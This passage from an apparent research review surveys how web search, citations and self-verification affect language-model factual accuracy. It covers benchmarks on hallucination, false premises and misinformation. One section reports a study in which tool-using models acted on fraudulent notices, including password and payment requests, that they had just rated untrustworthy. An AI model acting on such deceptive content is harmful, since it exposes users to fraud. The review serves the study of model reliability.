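Search can also lower accuracy if the useful passages add little and the unhelpful ones distract the model. On FreshQA questions whose answers never change, GPT-4's strict accuracy was already 64.3% without search and fell to 55.6% with Self-Ask, which uses search.

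Few published tests separate these causes, and many can't show whether search helped. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a test that asked six models questions in six languages every day for two weeks in February 2026. The questions were based on BBC News reports. The article traces errors to the question (which might contain a wrong name), the retrieved document or the model's reading of that document. All six models had web search, so the test couldn't compare their accuracy with and without it.

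Comparisons between companies' products have a different problem, because each product combines a model with its own search engine. Braintrust (2026), which sells software for evaluating AI systems, designed its August test to separate the model's effect from the search engine's. It ran GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and two other models without search and with the same outside search engine at two settings. It also ran the OpenAI and Anthropic models with their providers' own search tools. With the shared search engine, every model received results in the same format, so differences between models could not come from how their providers present results.

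### GPT-5 with browsing on and off

The simplest way to measure the effect of search is to run the same model on the same questions with and without it. OpenAI did this for GPT-5 in August 2025, using three sets of prompts that ask for long answers: LongFact's questions about concepts, LongFact's questions about specific things such as people and places, and FActScore's requests for biographies. OpenAI's o3 model split each answer into claims and checked them on the web. The table gives the share of claims that o3 marked as wrong.

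| Prompt set | gpt-5-thinking, off | gpt-5-thinking, on | o3, off | o3, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| FActScore biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

OpenAI states that gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer errors than o3 in both settings. The figures assigned to each model here are consistent with that, with ratios from 5.4 to 6.5. Weights & Biases' *GPT-5 Benchmark Scores* gives the same figures for the two models with browsing on.

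Browsing reduced errors most in biographies. OpenAI found errors in nearly a quarter of o3's biographical claims without browsing and in about one in eighteen with it. Browsing removed roughly three quarters of each model's errors on biographies, compared with between 24% and 43% on the LongFact prompts. This is likely because biographies are full of dates, jobs and places that a model may never have learned reliably, whereas LongFact asks about widely documented subjects.

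Changing the model reduced errors more than turning on search did. In all three sets, gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors from memory than o3 did with web access. The smallest differences in the table are weak evidence, because a grader that misjudges one claim in a hundred could create or hide the drop from 1.1% to 0.7%. The error rates also don't show whether browsing made the answers more or less complete.

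GPT-5 scored 55.8% on factual recall without search and 77.7% on the search test in Google's FACTS benchmark, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. The two parts use different questions, rather than the same questions with search on and off, so the 22-point difference is weak evidence of how much search adds.

### Harder questions with search enabled

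Short factual questions are now too easy to test a model that can search the web. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of SimpleQA correctly without web search and 95.1% with it. The paper therefore introduces a test that should be harder to solve with search.

HalluHard has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. After each of the first two answers, a second model plays the user and asks a follow-up question. The tested model has to cite a source for its factual claims. An automatic judge looks up the cited source, reads the full text where it can, including PDFs, and marks a claim as hallucinated if the source is wrong or doesn't support the claim. For programming, the judge counts answers that contain an invented package, import or function. The table gives the hallucination rates for the two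 models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without search.

| Domain | GPT-5.2-thinking, off | GPT-5.2-thinking, on | Claude Opus 4.5, off | Claude Opus 4.5, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
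| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search cut the average rate by 29% for GPT-5.2-thinking and by half for Opus 4.5. HalluHard measures whether the cited source supports a claim, so a true statement with the wrong citation counts against the model. The remaining rate of 30% or more therefore does not mean that three in ten claims were false. The test is especially hard for models without search, because they have to cite from memory. Human Progress reports that GPT-5 without internet access got 39% of its citations wrong in a separate evaluation of literature reviews.

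On research questions, models with search usually cited papers that exist but often attributed claims to them that the papers don't contain. Search cut the share of claims with a wrong reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. Even with search, the cited source didn't support 51.6% of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims and 29.5% of Opus 4.5's.

Some of these errors may be retrieval failures rather than careless reading. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the search results, so they could find a paper without getting the passage they needed. Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedic pages, while GPT-5.2-thinking cited more research papers. Fan and colleagues think this difference probably explains the gap between the two models. If so, part of Opus 4.5's advantage came from choosing sources that are easier to read.

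The judge's verdicts on whether a source supported a claim matched those of human annotators 87.9% of the time, but that check covered only about 120 claims, all from research questions. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

### Legal research

Law is a useful test of retrieval because companies sell specialist tools that search legal databases, and a made-up case can do real damage in court. In *Hallucination-free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested leading products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters after registering their questions and methods in advance. The tools gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of the questions. GPT-4 without retrieval did worse, but the products differed from GPT-4 in more than search, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from retrieval.

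HalluHard takes most of its legal questions from that study, so it is partly a follow-up with newer, general-purpose models. It also compares results with and without search, which the earlier study did not. Search lowered Opus 4.5's hallucination rate by nearly 12 points. GPT-5.2-thinking's rate rose by two points, which is well within chance for samples of roughly 1,500 claims. Reasoning effort affected GPT-5.2 more than search did. Without search, its rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 33.5% at the default medium setting and 25.7% at the highest.

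Many of these questions may be hard for reasons that search doesn't address. In one, a mechanic is on trial for assault, and a witness is to testify that the night before the crime, the mechanic talked about leaving to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The user asks whether the testimony is admissible. A search can find the rule on statements of intention, but the model still has to apply it.

The new HalluHard rates look no better than the older ones from Magesh and colleagues, but they can't show whether commercial legal AI tools have improved. HalluHard uses general web search and does not test those tools. It also counts individual claims over three answers, whereas Magesh and colleagues counted whole answers.

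### Ordinary users' questions

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published two months before HalluHard, reports that with browsing on, fewer than 1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong in each of five fields, including legal and regulatory questions. HalluHard reports a rate of 35.6% for the same model on legal questions with search. The two results can both be right, because OpenAI used prompts representative of ordinary ChatGPT conversations and counted factual errors, while HalluHard used difficult questions and counted claims that their citations didn't support.

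The same card contains a rare comparison of one model with and without search on prompts like those of real users. Samaa TV reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking's average hallucination rate was 10.9% without web access and 5.8% with it. According to AIgazine, the 5.8% is the share of responses with at least one major error, while 0.8% of individual claims were wrong. The 10.9% is probably also a rate per response, in which case search cut the number of seriously flawed answers by nearly half.

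Results for older models show why it matters to test both with and without browsing. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025), which draws on Mashable's coverage, gives error rates of 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, apparently without browsing. With browsing, AIgazine gives 8.8% for GPT-5.1 and 7.3% for GPT-5. If these figures use the same measure, GPT-5.1 was more reliable than GPT-5 without browsing but less reliable with it.

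The comparison depends on OpenAI's private prompts and its automatic grader. When OpenAI checked the grader used for GPT-5 against people, the two agreed on 75% of claims, though a manual review of the disagreements suggested that the grader tended to catch more real errors than people did. Rates for the same model also differ between cards. In the August 2025 card, OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking with browsing on made errors in 4.5% of claims and major errors in 4.8% of responses. The figures reported from the December card are 1.1% and 7.3%. The claim error rate fell while the response error rate rose, which suggests that the prompts or the grading had changed.

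Few tests compare a model's answers to realistic prompts with and without search. The August 2025 card tested realistic user prompts only with browsing on, and used public benchmarks to compare browsing on and off. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described no comparison with search off. Such a comparison should not be difficult to produce, because OpenAI already has new models rewrite replies from past ChatGPT conversations and could have them write each reply twice, once with search and once without.

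## What happens when sources are wrong or do not support the answer?

A search may return an outdated page, a deliberate falsehood or a page that doesn't settle the question. Citations let readers check an answer, though only if the cited page contains what the answer attributes to it.

### When a passage contradicts the model's training

Suppose a model learned in training that Lind directs the observatory, but the search returns a passage that names Okafor. The passage makes the model more likely to answer "Okafor", while its weights make it more likely to answer "Lind", and it may give either name.

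Researchers create such conflicts in two ways. The older method is to swap one name for another in a real passage, such as replacing "Lind" with "Okafor" in "Lind, who joined from the university in March, directs the observatory". The newer method is to write a complete false account, such as a news story about Okafor's appointment with a date, a career history and a quotation from the board. Huang reports that models were highly receptive to coherent false accounts when given no other outside text. The researchers who found this attributed part of the difference from name-swap experiments to more persuasive evidence. Unlike a newly written account, a passage with a swapped name can also contain traces of the original, such as details of Lind's career.

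Whether a study finds that models follow their memory or the passage therefore depends partly on how the researchers wrote the passages. Name-swap tests probably understate the danger from real misinformation, which people write to be convincing. Resisting the passage can also cause errors. If a model learned "Ruiz" in training and the page correctly names Lind, the model gives the wrong answer when it follows its memory.

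Astute RAG is designed to resolve such conflicts by tracking where each statement came from. It combines text the model generates from memory with the retrieved passages, labels each by origin, groups those that agree, and keeps the labels visible while resolving disagreements. The labels are meant to stop the model from treating repetition as independent confirmation, since several retrieved pages may copy one press release and several passages generated from memory may repeat one memorised error.

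Huang reports that adding the labels to the same system raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, but lowered it by 0.7 points on TriviaQA. The overall gain was 0.6 points. Such labels can help only when a passage's origin is a good sign of how reliable it is. In the observatory example, the current and outdated staff pages would both be labeled "retrieved", so their dates would be more useful.

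### Questions that assume a falsehood

The question itself can also contain false information. Someone who asks how far to live from a 5G tower to avoid its radiation has assumed that the radiation is harmful. A model that replies with a distance implicitly confirms that mistake.

Guo, Xu and Ritter (2025), in *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?*, built a test called EchoMist from such questions. They collected false claims and queries from chatbot conversations and social media, then had GPT-4 write more queries about the same claims. In 2,085 of the 2,691 queries, the user takes the claim for granted, and in the rest the user asks directly whether it is true. A language model scored each answer from 1 (endorses the falsehood) to 5 (corrects it completely and accurately). On a sample of 70 queries, its scores correlated closely with those of two human raters (0.92).

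All 15 models did worse when the user took the false claim for granted. Llama-3.1-70B endorsed the claim in 57% of its answers to these queries, GPT-4 in 37.3% and OpenAI's o1, the best of the group, in 25.8%. Llama could often identify the falsehood when asked about it directly but didn't when the question assumed it. It was right on 81.8% of multiple-choice questions about the truth of the same claims and of matching true ones, so ignorance was not the main cause of its errors.

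The models responded differently to claims that first appeared in 2025, because most of them had finished training before then. Most endorsed these claims in more than 70% of their answers and seldom suggested checking them. The three models that Guo and colleagues examined for uncertainty also gave worse answers when they were less sure about a claim, and tended to go along with the user.

Guo and colleagues tried two remedies. Self-Alert, which uses no outside information, has the model classify whether a query contains misinformation and, if so, adds a warning to its instructions before it answers. The retrieval method has GPT-4 break the query into claims and write a search for each, then gives the answering model a summary of snippets from the top five Google results. They also tested both methods on queries with true premises, because otherwise a model could score well by contradicting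 every premise.

Both methods helped, and performance on the true-premise queries stayed reasonable. GPT-4 improved more overall with retrieval (15.7%) than with Self-Alert (13.4%), but Self-Alert did more to reduce the worst answers, those that endorsed the falsehood. Guo and colleagues suggest that the search results added noise or conflicted with GPT-4's existing knowledge. Weaker models such as Llama-3.1-8B gained consistently more from retrieval, perhaps because they had less knowledge for a warning to bring out. A warning is also unlikely to help much with a rumour that started after training, because the model would lack the relevant knowledge. Even with these methods, more than half of the answers still scored 1 or 2.

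These models are old, and newer ones may challenge false premises more often. But in at least one more recent setting, models that could identify a claim as false still did not always respond accordingly.

### Acting on a notice the model distrusts

Software agents can act on what they read by making payments, sending messages and changing calendar entries. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that rates a notice as untrustworthy also declines to act on it. They wrote 196 false notices from fictional organisations and paired each with a legitimate one. Of the false notices, 79 were requests for passwords or payments, and 117 concerned logistics such as a changed schedule or location. The model first rated a notice's credibility on a seven-point scale, then received a user's request to act on it, along with simulated tools.

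Models often acted on notices they had just rated 3 or lower. Across the five models, the rate ranged from 27% of these cases for Gemini-3.6-Flash to 99% for Qwen3-14B. The table gives the share of all notices that each model acted on. For the warning, Kanaan and colleagues added a short message about misinformation to the rating procedure.

| Model | False notices, no rating | False notices, rating first | False notices, rating and warning | Legitimate notices, rating first | Legitimate notices, rating and warning |
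|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 75% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91% | 83% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 97% | 72% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 48% | 29% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

Asking for a rating made most of the models safer. Without that step, harmful actions rose by 15 points on average. A study that measures beliefs before behaviour may therefore underestimate how often a model would act on false text in ordinary use.

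The warning reduced harmful actions by Gemini-3.6-Flash the most, but it also cut the model's correct actions on legitimate notices from 89% to 48%. How much that matters depends on how common false notices are. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 notices were false, the warning would prevent 11 harmful actions and block about 390 legitimate ones.

The model took some of the harmful actions more because the user had explicitly asked for them than because it believed the notice. When users merely forwarded the notice and asked the model to deal with it appropriately, harmful actions fell to 54% of their earlier level, and legitimate actions fell by a similar proportion. Adding obvious signs of a scam lowered credibility ratings by almost one point but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points.

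The logistics notices are also unusual falsehoods because a model can't detect from the text alone that a meeting hasn't moved to another room, and the experiment gave it no way to check. Gemini-3.6-Flash refused every request for passwords or payments, so all its harmful actions concerned logistics. Kanaan and colleagues also did not separate actions that came with a warning to the user from those that did not, so some of the models may have warned the user while complying.

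### Does search explain the rise in false news claims?

The best-known evidence that search can make chatbots less truthful comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The May edition of its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) covered 11 chatbots and ten false claims then spreading online. According to Euronews (2025), NewsGuard writes neutral, leading and malicious versions of its prompts. The malicious versions imitate a user who wants to spread the claim, so the results don't show how often someone with an honest question gets a false answer.

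NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims in response to 35% of prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Refusals fell from 31% to zero over the same period. NewsGuard attributed the change to web search, which let chatbots answer questions about current events but exposed them to unreliable sites. The table also includes two NewsGuard audits from the summer of 2025, one from a June report and one from *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The table's last column excludes refusals from the total.

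| Audit | Repeated the claim | Refused | Corrected it | False, of prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

Between the two August audits, corrections rose by 14 points, almost as much as false answers. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledged in its press release that its broader failure rate, which also counts refusals, fell from 49% to 35%.

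False answers increased partly because chatbots refused fewer prompts. If the chatbots of August 2024 had answered every prompt with the same error rate as on those they did answer, they would have repeated false claims 26% of the time, which accounts for 8 of the 17 points. The other 9 points reflect a higher error rate among answers, but search may not be the cause. The prompts that chatbots used to refuse were probably harder than average, so answering them would raise the error rate even if nothing else changed.

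The July audit also fits poorly with NewsGuard's explanation. Refusals were already down to 5%, yet the chatbots' error rate among answered prompts was lower than in August 2024. A month later, false answers rose from 20% to 35%. Search is unlikely to have changed enough in a month to cause that increase. The false claims and breaking news change from one audit to the next, and ten claims are a small sample. In January 2026, NewsGuard put the rate at more than 28%.

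Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that companies gave chatbots web access and made them answer more prompts between the August audits. The effects of these changes can't be separated in the August figures, so the figures are consistent with search being harmful but don't establish that it was.

There is better evidence that search *can* bring in falsehoods. The Decoder reports that chatbots relied on Russian propaganda sites whose names resembled those of real news outlets. Blocking a website doesn't help much if the same text is available elsewhere. For example, Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the Russian propaganda network Pravda directly in March 2025 but then used the network's posts on the Russian platform VK.

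Refusals also make it harder to compare chatbots. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The gap was mainly due to refusals on topics that Beijing considers sensitive, which the failure rate counts the same as repeated falsehoods. NewsGuard defends counting refusals in its *Monthly AI False Claims Monitor*, arguing that developers want to provide accurate answers about the news. It also sells testing services to AI companies.

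### Chatbots compared with ordinary search

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that NPR ran with NewsGuard in July 2026. The researchers took 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had promoted and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. They put the questions to six chatbots with web access and four search engines. The search engines are a sensible baseline because people who don't ask a chatbot will often use one.

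The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time on average and failed less often than the search engines. NPR used a lenient standard for search engines, counting a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. The short AI summaries above search results did worse than the links below them. Chatbots and summaries can both use retrieval, so the difference between them must lie in the model, the choice of pages or how the system uses those pages. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the answers counted as failures contained useful context and links.

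The supply of reliable sources may explain why a chatbot succeeds on one story and fails on another. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR about a working paper in which AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when reliable sources were scarce and questionable ones were plentiful. NPR also found more state-aligned sources in the answers where Anthropic's Claude failed than in those where it succeeded. This correlation doesn't show that those sources caused the failures, since a story with few independent reports is harder for any system.

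The supply of reliable sources also varies by language. NewsGuard's *Reports* gives a 33% rate of pro-China falsehoods when users asked leading chatbots in Mandarin and 24% when they asked in English. The company points to the dominance of state-sponsored material in Mandarin media. But differences in the training text could produce the same pattern, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of training from those of search.

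Replacing open web search with carefully chosen sources can make models much more accurate. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that web search alone fell short, but models' accuracy in judging claims rose by 233% on average when researchers gave them summaries of articles by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. The summaries largely give the model a journalist's verdict, so the result is little evidence of how well models would judge claims that nobody has checked.

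### Rules that have changed and corrections that don't stick

A page can become misleading when the facts change after it is written. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity's fact-checkers and data scientists asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* names the five chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic topics such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. People rather than a model graded the answers.

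Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the sensitive civic questions. But chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several also presented rules for one part of the United Kingdom as UK-wide. A real government page could support either kind of answer, yet someone who relied on the answer could still miss out on a benefit or turn up to vote without the right document.

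Repeating a test daily can catch errors that a single test would miss, because the same question may get a correct answer one day and a wrong one the next. But it doesn't show whether an outdated answer came from the model's training or from an old page that the search returned.

Full Fact's August 2026 article, which lists 39 major errors from five months of checks, shows that language models can repeat an error even after a correction is published. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro kept identifying a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real after Full Fact had published its article on the image. Grok did the same with an AI-generated video of a protest. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake, repeatedly identifying genuine footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated. The list contains only failures, so it gives no error rate. Most of its examples involve images or video, and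 a text search may not connect a picture with the article that debunks it.

### What a citation can establish

A link beside a sentence may have an invented address. If the page is real, it may not support the sentence, and even if it does, the page may be wrong. The observatory question shows how a link can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

| Answer | Link | Page exists? | Page supports the answer? | Answer true? |
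|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ruiz directs it" | An invented address | No | No | No |
| "Lind directs it" | A page about telescope mirrors | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Ruiz directs it" | The three-year-old staff page | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Lind directs it" | The current staff page | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Software can check most links, but checking whether a page supports a statement requires reading it, and checking whether the statement is true requires looking beyond that page. A page may also support only part of a statement. If an answer states that Ruiz is an astronomer who has directed the observatory since 2015, a page that gives only Ruiz's profession covers half the sentence. Huang describes citation tests that check both whether the cited material covers the whole statement and whether each citation contributes something. With only the first test, a system could pass by attaching ten links to every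 sentence, as long as one of them supported it.

### From invented links to unsupported claims

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes an early test of whether chatbots could identify a source at all. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools in March 2025. The researchers picked ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from each article and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts that brought up the original article in the first three results of an ordinary Google search, so the task should have been easy.

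The tools seldom declined to answer when they couldn't find the article, and some invented links or cited copies on other sites. The paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones. Licensing deals between AI companies and publishers didn't guarantee accurate citations. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) gives figures that match this test's design. ChatGPT Search answered all 200 queries, getting 28% completely right and 57% completely wrong. Perplexity had the lowest failure rate, at 37%. These figures are for products from early 2025 and are mostly of historical interest now.

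By October 2025, a larger follow-up to an earlier BBC study had found wide differences between products. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports that 72% of Gemini's answers about the news had a sourcing problem, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for both Perplexity and Copilot. These figures include answers that gave no source and answers that credited the wrong one. A wrong source can falsely reassure readers, who would notice if there were no source to check.

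Google's AI Overviews appear above its search results, so they reach people who never chose to use a chatbot. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis checked factual claims in these summaries against the pages they cited. They found that the cited pages did not support about one claim in nine, NPR reports. Only a small fraction of these unsupported claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked citations. Google responded that a summary sometimes draws on several pages and that its system runs related searches in the background. That may explain where an uncited claim came from, but readers still have no cited page to check it against.

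On HalluHard's research questions, models with search rarely gave a wrong reference, but they often cited real papers that didn't support their claims. Checking only that the links work would miss most of these errors.

Choosing the evidence before writing a sentence can improve support. In what Huang calls local attribution, the system selects specific passages, groups them and then drafts each sentence from its group. Errors are easier to trace because every sentence has a known origin. More commonly, systems write first and then look for a matching page, which may cover the same subject without supporting the sentence. With either method, the answer can still be wrong if the source is false.

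In NPR's test, the researchers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who received medical treatment in France had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to a 2025 report in the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published such a report. The story came from a video that impersonated the magazine, and pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread it. A system that compared the answer only with the video would have found support for it. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it couldn't find official confirmation.

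Even a genuine and reliable source may be the wrong one for the question. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a test in which six chatbots answered questions about BBC stories from six regional services, only one of which publishes in English. The chatbots cited English Wikipedia most, and nine of the ten most-cited sites were mainly in English. An English page about a local event may give different figures from the local report, and a citation check that uses only the English page will not catch the difference.

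## Can a model fix its own draft by checking it?

A system can also have the model write a draft first and then check it claim by claim. The check may use only what the model already knows, or it may include a search for evidence. Either way, the rewrite can correct a false claim, leave it unchanged or make a true one false.

### Chain-of-Verification and Self-Refine

In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had a single model do all the checking in four steps. Their example is a request to name politicians born in New York City.

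1. The model drafts a list that includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.
2. It reads the draft and writes checking questions, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers each question in a new prompt that leaves out the draft. The answers are Chicago for Clinton, Queens for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg.
4. It compares the answers with the draft and writes a new list without Clinton and Bloomberg.

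The third step leaves out the draft because a model tends to repeat its earlier mistakes when they are in the prompt. On biographies, the FActScore was 60.8 when the model wrote and answered the questions in one prompt and 63.7 when it answered them separately. Adding a step that compared each answer with the draft raised the score to 71.4. Open questions worked better than yes/no questions, which models tended to answer with "yes" whether or not the fact was right.

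The experiments used Llama 65B, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. On 56 list questions, the average number of wrong names per answer fell from 2.95 to 0.68, and the number of right names fell from 0.59 to 0.38. That is a loss of more than a third of the right names, though Dhuliawala and colleagues call it relatively small. Biographies shrank from an average of 16.6 facts to 12.3, while their FActScore rose from 55.9 to 71.4. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 9.3 supported facts before and 8.8 after, while unsupported facts fell from 7.3 to 3.5. The method improved the lists and biographies mainly by removing claims. But on 418 questions with several answers each, the model found 46% of the right answers, up from 38%.

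*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used a looser procedure, in which the model drafts, criticises its draft and rewrites it using the criticism, for up to four rounds. This worked well for style. Evaluators preferred GPT-4's refined dialogue replies 74.6% of the time and its first attempts 25.4%. But none of the seven tasks tested factual accuracy. The nearest was school mathematics, where refinement raised GPT-4's score only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. Rereading a draft can show that a reply is dull or a keyword is missing, but not that a birthplace is wrong.

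### Does a second pass add any knowledge?

If a model can correct its answer without help, why didn't it get the answer right the first time, using the same weights? Jie Huang and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can correct themselves in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They had models answer, review their answers and try again, with no outside feedback. The table gives accuracy before and after two rounds.

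| Test | GPT-3.5, first answer | GPT-3.5, after review | GPT-4, first answer | GPT-4, after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 95.5% | 89.0% |
| Common-sense multiple choice | 75.8% | 41.8% | 82.0% | 80.0% |
| HotpotQA, without documents | 26.0% | 25.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

Earlier studies had reported gains on the same tests because they stopped the review as soon as an answer matched the answer key. Using this method, GPT-4 rose from 49% to 59% on HotpotQA, a test whose questions each require combining several facts. The key prevents the model from changing right answers into wrong ones, but it is not available in ordinary use. Debate between several copies of a model also did worse than a majority vote when both used the same number of responses. With nine responses per mathematics problem, ChatGPT scored 83.0% by debate and 88.2% by majority vote among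 independent responses.

These results are stronger evidence about reasoning than about facts. HotpotQA was the only test that depended on recalling facts, and it had 100 questions, so GPT-4's decline there amounts to six answers. *From Architecture to Output* tested recall more directly. None of the original answers in that study contained a self-correction, and when the researchers asked the models directly for the missing fact, the models got 2 of 111 items right. When the weights lack the answer, a separate checking question may even make matters worse. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that Chain-of-Verification without outside data can confirm a wrong answer.

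But models also make mistakes about things they know. Only about 17% of the names in Llama's lists were right, yet it answered about 70% of the separate questions about those names correctly. The two figures measure different tasks, and "Where was Michael Bloomberg born?" is probably easier than recalling everyone born in a city. The method works because it replaces a hard question with several easier ones. Self-checking can therefore fix some recoverable errors, which rewording the question would also correct, but it does little to fix persistent ones.

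### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and may propose, check and replace several possible answers as they reason. Much of what Chain-of-Verification did with separate prompts can now happen in a single response.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) measured how reasoning affects answers to factual questions. They compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off, so the weights stayed the same. Reasoning raised the chance that at least one of many sampled answers was right, sometimes nearly doubling it, even though about 90% of the questions in one of the two test sets needed only a single fact.

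Part of the gain from reasoning came from extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on SimpleQA Verified still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. The rest came from recalling related facts. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without reasoning and the right one after listing the earlier kings. The researchers extracted such facts from the reasoning, removed any that revealed the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning off. This recovered most of the benefit, which is good evidence that a model can use related facts to recall a fact it failed to recall directly.

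The facts a model recalls while reasoning can be false, though. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when every checkable fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, but Gekhman and colleagues still found a gap, though a smaller one, when they compared different attempts at the same question.

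Reasoning can also lead a model to give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise get right. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 on trivia questions with reasoning off and on. The table shows the results as shares of all questions.

| Model size (parameters) | Wrong answer became right | Right answer became wrong | Net gain |
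|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 12.3% | 5.4% | 6.9 points |
| 4 billion | 12.2% | 5.8% | 6.3 points |
| 8 billion | 11.7% | 7.5% | 4.2 points |
| 14 billion | 10.5% | 6.8% | 3.7 points |
| 32 billion | 10.2% | 6.3% | 4.0 points |

Reasoning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4%, but the model also got about one in seven of the questions it had answered correctly without reasoning wrong. The reasoning in these cases often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". Some of the changes may be due to chance, since two runs in the same mode can also give different answers.

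Reasoning seems to help with checking finished text too. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models found and corrected false passages better with reasoning on. On a second test set, models with reasoning on caught more errors but expressed uncertainty less often, which is a drawback when a model lacks the relevant information.

None of this shows that better reasoning makes models less truthful overall. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 sources on that question and found no matched comparison in which an intervention improved reasoning but reduced factual reliability.

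### Revising a draft against retrieved evidence

An outside source can correct an error that a model would repeat however often it reread its draft. In *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022), a language model writes questions about each part of the draft, and the software sends them to Google and selects the most relevant snippet for each. The model then compares the draft with each snippet in turn. If the two disagree, it identifies the incorrect words and changes as little as possible. One worked example in its prompt concerns how often airflow switches between the nostrils. The draft gives the interval as 45 minutes and an article gives it as about two hours, so the edit replaces the number and leaves the other sentences unchanged. The software rejects very large edits and returns the new text with up to five supporting snippets.

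Gao and colleagues compared RARR with an older editor, EFEC. *PURR* (2023) describes EFEC as a smaller model that was trained on a fact-checking dataset and reads all the evidence at once. Both editors received the same drafts and evidence. Human annotators judged what share of sentences the evidence fully supported, and whether the revision completely kept the draft's intent. Each row of the table covers 150 drafts.

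| Drafts | Support, RARR | Intent kept, RARR | Support, EFEC | Intent kept, EFEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions answers | 35.4% → 43.4% | 90.0% | 35.4% → 48.3% | 16.0% |
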